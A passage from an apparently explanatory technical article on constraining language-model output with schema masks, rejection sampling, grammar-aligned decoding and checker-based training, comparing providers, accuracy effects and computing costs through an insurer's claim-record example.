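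The two engines differed mainly in speed. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed generation by 1.6 to 3.7 percent on four of the five models. The fifth ran 8 percent faster, which Chavan attributes to variation between runs. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds in the worst case. It slowed generation by 9 to 13 percent on four of the five models.

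Chavan also asked whether a mask could make up for a smaller model. With XGrammar, the 1B Llama model scored well above the unmasked 3B model but slightly below the masked 3B model. He concluded that larger models keep an advantage where errors come from misunderstanding the task. The evidence is thin, because the masked models' content scores differ by about one task at most.

Chavan worked alone, designed the tasks by hand and collected only one output for each combination of model, task and engine. His 100 percent validity also depends on using schemas that both engines could handle. Geng and colleagues found much lower rates when they tested older versions of the same engines on long GitHub schemas.

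### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let developers enforce

All three companies let developers attach a JSON Schema to a request. Google describes the feature for its Gemini models in Google's *Structured outputs* and lists the schema keywords it has added in Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. The providers support different parts of JSON Schema:

| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
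|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a fixed list | Yes | Yes, but capital letters may differ | Yes |
| Alternative structures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optional fields | No, but a field can allow `null` | Up to 24 per request | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic return an error when a schema uses a feature they don't support. Most of Anthropic's developer libraries avoid the error by changing the schema before they send it. They would remove the insurer's `"maximum": 5000` and add the limit to the field's description, which the model reads. The limit is then a learned constraint. Some of the libraries also check the finished record against the original schema, so they would catch an amount of 50,000 after the model had written it.

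Anthropic's guarantee does not cover capitalization, even when the schema is fully supported. If the list of allowed values contains "Conversation topic 3", the model may write "Conversation Topic 3", and the response completes without an error. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when they compare these values.

OpenAI supports fewer features on fine-tuned models and doesn't enforce patterns or numeric limits in their output. If an insurer fine-tuned an OpenAI model on its own rules, the mask would no longer enforce the format of its claim numbers.

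Both providers combine the mask with learned constraints. OpenAI trained its models to follow schemas, which brought validity to 93 percent on its own test in 2024. Adding the mask raised it to 100 percent. Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the required format.

The insurer could also use a schema for some of its wording rules. It could put the message to the customer in one field and the disclaimer in another, with "This is not financial advice" as the only value allowed there. Its software would then display both.

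The ban on "guaranteed" is harder to put into a schema. JSON Schema has a `not` keyword for excluding values, but Anthropic doesn't support it and OpenAI's list of supported features doesn't include it. Programmers often use a lookahead, which checks the characters ahead before accepting the current one, to stop a regular expression from matching text that contains a given word. Anthropic doesn't support lookaheads either. An automaton can enforce the ban, so a regular expression without a lookahead must exist, but it has to account for every partial spelling of the word. Anthropic warns that complex patterns may cause errors.

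Banning individual tokens is a separate feature, which OpenAI has offered through a setting called `logit_bias`. Anthropic's guide to structured outputs lists no such setting. It is uncertain whether OpenAI and Google still accept token bans on their current models, so a developer should test the exact model before relying on a ban. If no ban is available, the insurer can use rejection sampling instead.

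## What enforcement does to the rest of the text

Rejection sampling is slow, but it preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid replies. If the model assigns one valid reply three times the probability of another, the insurer will receive the first one three times as often. Masking doesn't preserve these ratios, so a rule can also change parts of the reply that it doesn't apply to.

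### The distribution a mask should match

Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the model gives to a complete text *y*. Rejection sampling draws from the conditional distribution

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is valid}]}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')\,\mathbf{1}[y' \text{ is valid}]$$

*Z* is the valid mass, the total probability of all texts that satisfy the rule. Dividing the probability of every valid text by *Z* keeps the ratios between those probabilities the same. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that rejection sampling needs 1/*Z* attempts on average to produce a valid text.

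Suppose every text has two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The second token is valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

| First token | Probability | Valid ending | Both | Share under the ideal | Share under a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

Valid texts have a total probability of 0.099, so rejection sampling needs about ten attempts to produce one, and 91 percent of the texts it accepts begin with B. A mask allows both A and B, because both can still lead to a valid text. Masked decoding therefore begins with A 90 percent of the time and is then forced into one of the rare valid endings.

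Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. If *α_t* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t*, the mask produces a valid text *y* with probability

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

For a text that begins with A, the divisors are 1 and 0.01, so the mask makes the text 100 times as probable as before. For a text that begins with B, they are 1 and 0.9, so the mask makes it only 1.1 times as probable. The increase is largest for the texts in which the mask blocked the most probability.

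In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the effect in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. When they asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model complied about 90 percent of the time. They then added a mask that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. Eight of those strings end in 1, but only 30 percent of the masked outputs did. The model was about equally likely to begin with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask allowed only 00000.

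### Correcting the mask

An exact decoder would weight each possible next token by the chance that the model, continuing without a mask, would end up with a valid text. Park and colleagues call this chance expected future grammaticality. Writing it as *c*, the correct probability of token *v* after text *s* is

$$p^*(v \mid s) \propto p(v \mid s) \cdot c(s, v)$$

In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 and B gets 0.1 × 0.9, so B ends up with 91 percent. An ordinary mask in effect replaces every positive *c* with 1. Ctrl-G, described earlier, uses the same kind of weight but estimates it with a second, simpler model.

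Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns *c* from the language model's own outputs:

1. Set *c* to 1 for every extendable prefix. The first text is then an ordinary masked text.
2. Generate a text and record how much probability the mask removed at each step.
3. Work backwards through the text. At each position, add up the probabilities of the possible next tokens, each multiplied by its own *c*, and use the sum as the new estimate.
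4. Generate the next text with the new estimates, and repeat.

If the first text begins with A, the algorithm finds that only 1 percent of the probability after A goes to valid continuations. It lowers *c* for A to 0.01, which gives the next text a 92 percent chance of beginning with B. After a text begins with B, *c* for B drops to 0.9, and the chance of B settles at the correct 91 percent.

The estimates approach the true values as samples accumulate, provided the model's texts eventually end. But the algorithm needs many samples for the same prompt, and the first is no better than an ordinary masked text, so an insurer that sends one reply to each customer would gain nothing from it.

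Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs, while the ordinary mask produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and the mask produced 363. On some problems, ASAp's distribution had barely moved toward the ideal one after 2,000 samples.

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2025) explain in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that ASAp becomes slow when there are many possible errors, because it must encounter each error before it can account for it. Their method accepts some distortion in return for speed. *AdapTrack* presents a decoder that backtracks to earlier tokens, depending on how much probability the checker has removed.

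Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) proposed another correction, sequential Monte Carlo, which works on many partial texts at once. In Loula and colleagues' version, the program repeats three steps:

- **Extend:** add one masked token to each partial text.
- **Reweight:** multiply each text's weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place at that step.
- **Resample:** draw a new set of partial texts in proportion to their weights. This copies the heavy ones and drops most of the light ones.

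With ten texts, typically nine begin with A and one with B. At the second step, each A text gets a weight of 0.01 and the B text gets 0.9, so the B text has 91 percent of the total weight. However, there is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten begins with B, and reweighting can't add one that does. With 50 texts, that chance drops to about 0.5 percent.

The program can also apply checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as running unfinished code on a test case. It treats a text that fails such a check as one that later tokens can't fix.

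Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten partial texts, using Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct to turn questions into database queries. Accuracy was 53.1 percent without a mask, 55.9 percent with one and 59.7 percent with reweighting. The full method, which also checked that each column belonged to the right table, reached 62.0 percent. The researchers call the gains from reweighting modest and suggest that masks may distort code-like output less than ordinary prose. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) note in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that plain masking is still widely used because it is simple.

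These corrections restore the model's relative probabilities for valid texts. If the model assigns most of that probability to texts with the wrong answer, most of the corrected outputs will also contain the wrong answer.

### The dispute over formats and reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that strict formats make models worse at reasoning. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The reasoning tasks were school mathematics problems (from the GSM8K benchmark), joining the last letters of several words, and tracking objects as people swap them. Scores usually fell as the format became stricter, and they were lowest in JSON mode. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

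Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. The prompts specified a reasoning field and an answer field, but JSON mode doesn't enforce an order. On the last-letter task, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode put the answer first, so the written reasoning couldn't affect the answer.

Another large drop occurred without a mask. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87 percent when the prompt just asked for JSON and 23 percent when it also specified a schema. Software couldn't parse 60 percent of the model's JSON answers on that benchmark. These parsing failures, which a mask prevents, probably explain most of the drop.

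Tam and colleagues later tested gpt-4o-mini with OpenAI's schema mask, Structured Outputs:

| Task | Free text | Format in the prompt | JSON mode | Schema mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The schema mask did better than JSON mode on every task, and it either beat free text or came within three points of it. Rewording the prompt changed most scores by several points, so these differences are small.

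Kurt disputed the study's conclusion in *Say What You Mean*, a November 2024 post on the blog of .txt, which sells software for structured output. According to Dylan Castillo's post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Kurt showed that the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of a language model to extract the answers. Castillo found this compelling but, as his title suggests, still concluded that structured output can hurt performance.

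Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested schema masks on three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model solved 1,000 short problems, such as two-step sums and logic puzzles. When only the prompt specified the format, 61.5 percent of the outputs fit the schema and 19.7 percent contained the right answer. With the mask, nearly all outputs fit, but only 11.0 percent were right. The schema had a single answer field, which left the models no room to work anything out.

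The difference was smaller for software that reads the outputs, because many of the right answers in the prompted outputs didn't fit the schema. The software could have used 12.0 percent of the prompted outputs and 11.0 percent of the masked ones. More seriously, the share of outputs that fit the schema but were wrong rose from 49.5 percent with prompting to 88.9 percent with masking, and a format check can't catch those errors.

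Ray's calendar test is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into JSON, and every output was valid with or without the mask. The mask lowered the share of correct outputs from 91.5 to 48.0 percent, although the model only had to copy details from the request. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only error was the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. If the mask had generally disrupted the model, dates and names should have suffered too. The pattern may reflect a quirk of this schema or software. In Ray's main test, one model's accuracy under the same schema changed when he ran it with different software. Someone should repeat the calendar test before treating the loss as typical.

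Reddy and colleagues separated the effect of the mask from the effect of the prompt. They gave six open models problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Their schema put a list of steps before the answer to give the models room to reason. The last column shows the researchers' remedy, in which the model writes an unconstrained draft before the masked output.

| Model size | Plain prompt | Format in the prompt | Format in the prompt, plus mask | Draft, then mask |
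|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Describing the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most about 5 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9 to 28. But the first two columns count right answers in any form. When the researchers also required valid JSON, the 7B model scored 40.4 percent with prompting alone and 43.6 percent with the mask. By the same standard, five of the six models scored higher on GSM8K with the mask than with prompting alone.

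Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to openings that the model would rarely choose. In one example, the model has to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81, and the schema allows only an answer. The model would normally begin with a sentence, but the mask forces it to start with a brace and a field name. It then writes 27, the value of 2*x* − 1, instead of 14, the value of *x*.

Grammar-aligned decoding would help little in this example. Every valid text has the same opening, so forcing that opening doesn't change the relative probabilities of valid texts. The ideal distribution would therefore also favour 27. The model needs to work out the answer before it fills in the field.

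In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first solves the problem in ordinary text, then writes the JSON under the mask with that draft in its context. The draft makes both the format and the right answer more probable, so the mask removes less probability.

This raised the scores by 6 to 23 points, but converting a correct draft produced a correct final answer only 73 to 84 percent of the time in the four models checked. Part of the gain may come from the extra text. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the gain for the 1.5B model shrank from 23 points to about 3.

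Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) do something similar in one pass in *Thinking Before Constraining*. They let the model reason freely until it writes a trigger token, which turns on the mask. Reasoning first doesn't always prevent the loss. Reddy and colleagues tested a 1.5B reasoning model that scored 63.2 percent on MATH500 without a required format. It scored 51.2 percent when they applied the mask only to its final answer, and 62.6 percent when a second model turned its draft into JSON.

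These studies conflict largely because they differed in whether the schema left room for reasoning before the answer and whether a right answer in broken JSON counted as a success. Chavan's extraction tasks, where masks raised content scores, needed little reasoning and penalized values in the wrong format. Those differences don't explain Ray's calendar result or the losses on MATH500, where the schema left room for the steps. Reddy's largest model had 14 billion parameters and Ray's had 3 billion, so the losses may be smaller in the much larger models that companies now sell.

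### Moving probability by training

Some of the loss may come from how developers train their models. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models with and without masks. Base models, trained only to predict the next token, often did better with a mask. Models further trained to follow instructions often did worse on writing tasks, though not on classification. Schall and de Melo found that masks push models away from their usual prose into wording they give lower probability. They suggest that instruction training may weaken structured output, and recommend including structured formats in that training.

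Unlike a mask, training can change the 0.9 probability that the model in the earlier example gives to A. Suppose a developer generates many texts from that model, keeps the valid ones and fine-tunes the model on them. About 91 percent of the valid texts begin with B. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training texts, so a perfectly trained model would begin with B 91 percent of the time and always finish with a valid ending, leaving nothing for a mask to remove.

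Reinforcement learning with a checker can approach the same result. Let the reward *r* be 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one, and let *β* be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best possible outcome of training is then

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Every valid text gains the same factor, e^(1/*β*), so the ratios between valid texts don't change. With *β* = 0.2, the factor is 148 and the total probability of valid texts rises from 10 to 94 percent, while B still accounts for 91 percent of that total. Real training only approximates this outcome, and only for prompts similar to the training prompts. Without the penalty, training could settle on a single valid text and repeat it. Tuccio and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to output that has to follow a grammar.

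A developer can switch off a mask, but training changes the weights the model uses for everything else. In the studies described earlier, DPO on banned phrases, unlearning, and training with required terms in every example all had side effects, but FTPO left story quality almost unchanged.

Those studies mostly measured abilities close to the trained rule, such as writing stories after being trained to avoid certain phrases. They don't show whether training a model to write claim records would make it worse at arithmetic. The results from Ray and from Reddy and colleagues, who didn't train their models on the required formats, don't show this either.

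An insurer can test how enforcement affects the rest of its own model's output. For training, it can give the model the same tasks before and after, using ones unrelated to claim records, such as explaining a policy or adding up a bill. For a mask, it can run the same claims with the mask on and off, and count correct values and valid records separately.

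## What enforcement costs

Enforcing a rule also takes computing time. The developer pays for some of it before the first reply, by preparing a schema or training a model, and for the rest with every reply. The total for *R* replies is roughly

$$\text{cost} = F + R \cdot a \cdot b \cdot n \cdot c$$

where *F* is the one-off work, *a* the average number of attempts per reply, *b* the number of partial texts the decoder carries at once, *n* the number of tokens in each text, and *c* the cost of one token, including any checking.

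| Method | One-off work (*F*) | Each token (*c*) | Texts at once (*b*) | Attempts (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | milliseconds to seconds | model and mask | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained beam search | little | model and search | several to thousands | 1 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | as for a mask | model, mask and other checks | ten or more | 1 |
| Backtracking | little | model and pattern search | 1 | parts of the text repeat |
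| Rejection sampling | little | model only | 1 | depends on the valid mass |
| Training | hours or days of computing | model only | 1 | 1 |
| System prompt | minutes of writing | model, with a longer input | 1 | 1 |

The choice of method largely determines which of these drawbacks a system has. For example, Dinu and colleagues' trained translation models avoided the search that made constrained decoding more than three times as slow.

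### Why a mask can be nearly free

A simple mask engine tests every token in the vocabulary at every step, and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) measured an engine of this kind at 66 milliseconds per token for general JSON. The model itself takes about 6 milliseconds per token on a fast graphics processor (GPU), so the check would take about ten times as long as the model's own computation.

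XGrammar does most of the checking before generation begins. It uses an automaton with a stack, like the one described earlier for nested claim records. If the model has written `"C-10`, the current position in the claim-number rule determines whether `42` may follow, whatever the stack holds. The engine can compute these results in advance and store them for each position. For a token like `]}`, which closes a list and then a record, the engine has to check the stack during generation to see whether both are open.

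The engine has to check few tokens against the stack. For JSON and Llama 3.1, there were 1,134, less than 1 percent of the vocabulary. The engine rejects most of these in advance too, based on what can follow each rule anywhere in the grammar, which leaves 120 to check during generation. These and some smaller improvements cut the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018.

The engine also hides the remaining work. The mask for the next token depends only on the text so far, and so do the model's probabilities. The computer's main processor (CPU) can therefore prepare the mask while the GPU runs the model. *Attention Meets Reachability* gives the time for one step as

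$$T_{\text{step}} = \max(T_{\text{model}},\, T_{\text{mask}}) + T_{\text{sync}} + T_{\text{select}}$$

where the last two terms are the time to bring the results together and to choose a token. As long as the mask is ready before the model finishes, its computation adds nothing. Dong and colleagues measured 6.2 milliseconds per token without a schema and 6.3 with one. With 16 requests at once, the times were 9.0 and 9.2.

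Engines have since become faster. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports computing masks up to 700 times as fast as the best earlier method for programming languages, and up to 30 times as fast for JSON schemas. By the formula above, a user would notice the speedup only where computing the mask had taken longer than running the model, or where the software made the GPU wait for the mask.

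Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found more overhead than Dong and colleagues did. He had predicted that a JSON mask would at least halve the speed of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. With 8 or 32 requests at once, the mask slowed Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 1.05 to 1.07 and Qwen3-8B by 1.19 to 1.27. Verma thinks the engine probably did most of the mask work while the model was running, but he measured only the overall speed.

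### Many requests at once

A server usually processes many requests as a batch on the GPU, and the time per step rises slowly as the batch grows. But each request needs its own mask, and if the CPU computes the masks one after another, their total time grows in proportion to the batch size.

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, estimated how much time masking adds under a rule requiring the model to choose one of 1,000 tool names. With 128 requests, the model needed about 10 milliseconds per step. The masks took 0.8 milliseconds with XGrammar and 3.7 with LLGuidance, another open-source engine. Xu and Bouyarmane assume that the CPU starts on the masks only after the GPU has finished, so these times add to every step. If the CPU computed the masks while the GPU was running, as Dong and colleagues describe, either time would fit within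 the 10 milliseconds.

XGrammar did much worse in their test of the whole system. With 256 requests at once, vLLM completed 104 requests per second without a mask and 7.5 with XGrammar. The masks took too little time to explain the difference. A tool name needed about three tokens and each mask took about 6 microseconds, while 7.5 requests per second is one every 133 milliseconds. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute the slowdown to running XGrammar through vLLM, which prepared the grammar again for each request and added scheduling work. XGrammar took 75 milliseconds to prepare this list, so preparing it for one request after another would account for more than half of the 133 milliseconds.

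Xu and Bouyarmane, who work at Amazon, were testing their own competing engine. It handles only choices from a fixed list, computes every mask in advance and bypasses that route. It completed 219 requests per second, more than vLLM without a mask, because the mask shortened the average reply from 8.7 tokens to 3.2.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) presents a method that avoids waiting for the CPU by keeping the mask on the GPU. In the paper's tests on a single machine, the speedup disappeared at 16 simultaneous requests, but the method still saved memory.

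### A new schema for every request

The insurer can prepare its claim schema once and use it for years, but an assistant that chooses among software tools may get a different set of tools, and so a different grammar, with every request. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 1,908 tools. The engine could reuse a stored grammar 99 percent of the time when all requests used the same set, but never when each request drew its own set at random.

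Most of the smaller structures within the grammars still repeated. With 100 tools per request, 80 percent had appeared before, and with 500 tools, 96 percent had. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for these structures so that different grammars can share them. It also postpones most of the preparation, computing a mask only when the model first reaches a position that needs it. On a set of realistic tool calls, preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar.

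Li and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, using the schemas that Geng and colleagues had collected:

| Version | Preparation | Each mask |
|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 4,960 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Masks computed only when needed | 612 ms | 0.72 ms |
| Parts shared between grammars | 535 ms | 0.33 ms |
| Repeated elements compressed | 5 ms | 0.13 ms |

In the second row, work moves from preparation to generation. The last step helps with rules such as "at most 500 characters", which would otherwise need a separate mask for every possible character count.

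In complete systems, the speedup grew with batch size. For Llama-3.1-8B, XGrammar-2 raised output from 83 to 96 tokens per second with a single request, and from 738 to 1,938 with a batch of 128. Li and colleagues report that response times stayed within 6 percent of those without a mask.

If a developer uses a schema only once, a library that prepares quickly can be the better choice even if it computes each mask more slowly. For the list of 1,000 tool names, LLGuidance needed 3 milliseconds to prepare and 0.085 milliseconds per mask, while XGrammar needed 75 milliseconds to prepare and 0.006 milliseconds per mask. If none of this work runs at the same time as the model's, XGrammar catches up only after about 900 tokens, whereas a tool name is three tokens long.

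All of these engines receive the grammar before the model starts writing. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies the harder case where new rules arrive after the model has written part of the text.

### A study that found long delays

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favourable result in *When Correct Isn't Usable*. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, served with vLLM on a cloud platform. Each reply had to be a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. Replies took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with a mask as with a plain prompt.

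Galeone and colleagues also tested their own alternative, AloLab, a program that improves the system prompt. It runs the model on sample problems, then has Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for patterns in the failures and rewrite the prompt. The table shows the share of replies that were both valid JSON and correct.

| Model | Simple format prompt | Mask alone | Mask plus prompt | AloLab prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
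| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 19.6% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 0.0% | 15.3% | 22.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 46.9% | 85.8% |

Gemma scored zero with the simple prompt because it wrapped every JSON object in formatting marks that the software couldn't read. AloLab detected this and added an instruction to leave them out. With AloLab's instructions, replies took between 0.71 and 1.06 times as long as with the simple prompt. Five optimization runs for one model and one set of problems took 5,000 to 10,000 model calls, which are needed only once.

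Verma also used vLLM, GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B, and found a slowdown of at most 7 percent for that model. The model and the task therefore can't explain the difference, but two other factors might.

One is the length of the replies. Verma and Dong and colleagues measured the time per token, while Galeone and colleagues compared the times of whole replies. Neither of their masked set-ups told the model to write JSON. Without that instruction, a model may fill its reply with white space until it reaches the token limit (512 here), as an earlier section described. If a plain reply had 142 tokens, a masked reply that ran to the limit would take 3.6 times as long at the same speed. More than half of Gemma's replies under the mask alone were exact duplicates of one another, which also suggests that the text had degenerated.

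Length probably explains only part of the 8.2-fold difference. For length alone to produce it, the plain replies would have to average about 62 tokens, which is short for a worked solution. The other likely cause is a slow mask engine. Galeone and colleagues cite the papers behind Outlines and SynCode for their method, and both engines are older than XGrammar. When Dong and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B in the same serving software with each engine, it took 44.2 milliseconds per token with Outlines and 6.8 with XGrammar, a factor of 6.5. Chavan tested Outlines more recently and found a slowdown of only 9 to 13 percent on most models, so the version and the serving software matter too.

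The loss of accuracy is easier to reproduce than the delay. In Verma's test, adding a mask to a prompt that asked for JSON lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 80.5 to 55.2 percent, close to the 52.5 percent in the table. Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points. A developer who tests how a mask affects accuracy can also time whole replies in the same run.

### Generating until the rule is met

Rejection sampling needs no mask engine, and its cost depends on the valid mass *p*, the chance that one attempt satisfies the rule. Let *N* be the average number of attempts. The first attempt always takes place. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the program is back where it started, with *N* more attempts to expect:

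$$N = 1 + (1-p)N \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{1}{p}$$

The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. To get a valid reply 99 percent of the time, the insurer must allow enough attempts to bring that chance down to 1 percent.

| Valid mass | Average attempts | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

This assumes that every attempt is a fresh random draw, whereas greedy decoding would produce the same invalid reply each time. It also assumes one value of *p*, but prompts differ. If half of the customers' messages have a valid mass of 1 and the other half 0.1, the average valid mass is 0.55, which would imply 1.8 attempts per message. The actual average is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 attempts, because the difficult messages account for most of them.

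Failed attempts cost less when the program can stop them early, as it can for a forbidden word but not for a missing disclaimer.

Sequential Monte Carlo, described in the previous section, keeps a fixed number of partial texts regardless of the valid mass. With ten texts, as in Loula and colleagues' test, it generates about as many tokens as rejection sampling does on average at *p* = 0.1. Compared with sequential Monte Carlo, rejection sampling would need on average a fifth as many texts at *p* = 0.5 and a hundred times as many at *p* = 0.001.

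Generating several texts at once takes more memory, because the GPU stores intermediate results for each one, but it is faster than generating them one after another. In Dong and colleagues' measurements, a step for 16 requests took only about one and a half times as long as a step for one. An insurer with an idle GPU could therefore start 16 attempts at once, and if each passed with probability *p* = 0.1, at least one would pass 81 percent of the time. On a busy server, those attempts would take the place of other customers' requests.

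### When training pays for itself

Training happens only once, but it takes a lot of computation. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a typical set-up for reinforcement learning with a checker, which used eight H100 GPUs and 95,373 prompts, with eight responses to each. Training went through the prompts four times for most models, producing about 3 million responses per model. *VerIF* used 22,000 instructions with 16 responses each, and a second model with 32 billion parameters to judge the requirements that code couldn't check.

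Suppose that training takes eight GPUs for a day, or 192 GPU-hours, and replaces a decoding method that makes each token *k* times as expensive. Every GPU-hour of ordinary generation then saves *k* − 1 GPU-hours, so the training pays for itself after

$$H = \frac{192}{k-1}$$

With 1,000 banned patterns, Paech and colleagues' backtracking sampler lost 69 percent of its speed, so each token took about 3.2 times as long (1/0.31). The break-even workload, *H*, is therefore about 86 GPU-hours of ordinary generation. The sampler would use 278 GPU-hours for that workload, the same as 192 for training plus 86 for generation.

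| Method that training replaces | Cost per token (*k*) | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking, 8,000 patterns | 25 | 8 GPU-hours |
| Backtracking, 1,000 patterns | 3.2 | 86 GPU-hours |
| Rejection sampling, half of the attempts fail | 2 | 192 GPU-hours |
| JSON mask, Verma's slowest case | 1.27 | 711 GPU-hours |
| JSON mask, Dong and colleagues, one request | 1.016 | about 11,900 GPU-hours |

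These figures only illustrate the calculation. They come from different studies, models and machines, the day of training is an assumption, and Paech and colleagues call their slowdowns worst cases. The calculation also leaves out the work of collecting training data and treats the two methods as equally reliable. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, training raised one model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, from 81.1 to 92.2, so some failures remained. If the insurer's trained model still fails too often and the insurer keeps the mask, it incurs both the training and the slowdown.

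The amount of text matters as much as the slowdown. If the insurer sends 10,000 replies a day with 200 tokens each, generating those 2 million tokens takes about seven and a half minutes at 4,460 tokens per second, the speed Verma measured for Llama-3.1-8B without a mask. Assuming that speed needs one GPU, the insurer would take almost two years to reach 86 GPU-hours of generation. If the lawyers change the list of banned phrases before then, the insurer has to train again before it has recovered the GPU time used for the first run.

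## Rules and inputs the model was not trained on

When an insurer's lawyers ban a new phrase, a programmer can add it to the decoding mask the same day. A model trained to follow such bans will leave the phrase out only if what it learned from other rules generalizes to the new one.

Compliance can also change even if the list of rules stays the same. The lawyers might cut the maximum length of a reply from 200 words to 150, or someone might reword the system prompt. After a storm, many more customers might ask whether the insurer is certain to pay, and the model is more likely to use the word "guaranteed" when answering that question.

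### Learning rules from a checker

Most of the evidence on new rules comes from reinforcement learning with a checker, described earlier. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* applied this method to Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. Each training prompt combined an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe, with one to six rules, such as "at most 20 sentences". The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A short Python function checked each rule, and a response's total reward was the sum of the rewards for the rules it met.

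The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response only with the others to the same prompt. If response *i* earns the reward *r_i*, training pushes its probability up or down according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a prompt has three rules and four responses meet 3, 2, 2 and 1 of them. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the responses get normalized scores of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Nobody has to write a reference answer, so it is easy to add prompts and rules. The Python functions don't test whether the recipe is good.

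### Familiar rules and new ones

IFEval, the usual benchmark for this skill, draws its rules from 25 templates. IFBench combines 58 new templates with user requests to make 300 test prompts. One template requires two statements for every question, and another requires every *n*th word to be in French. The researchers trained the model on IFEval's 25 templates and 29 more of their own, none of which appear in IFBench. IFEval therefore tests the trained model on familiar kinds of rules and IFBench on new ones.

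The table also shows results on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests. For the last row, the researchers added a reward model that scores each response's general quality.

| Tülu 3, 8B | Familiar rules (IFEval) | New rules (IFBench) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with the checker | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with the checker and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

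The paper's introduction reports gains from 82.4 to 92.2 and from 28.9 to 45.9. The starting scores come from a later version of Tülu 3 than the one the researchers trained, and the results tables list the trained model's second score as 44.6, not 45.9.

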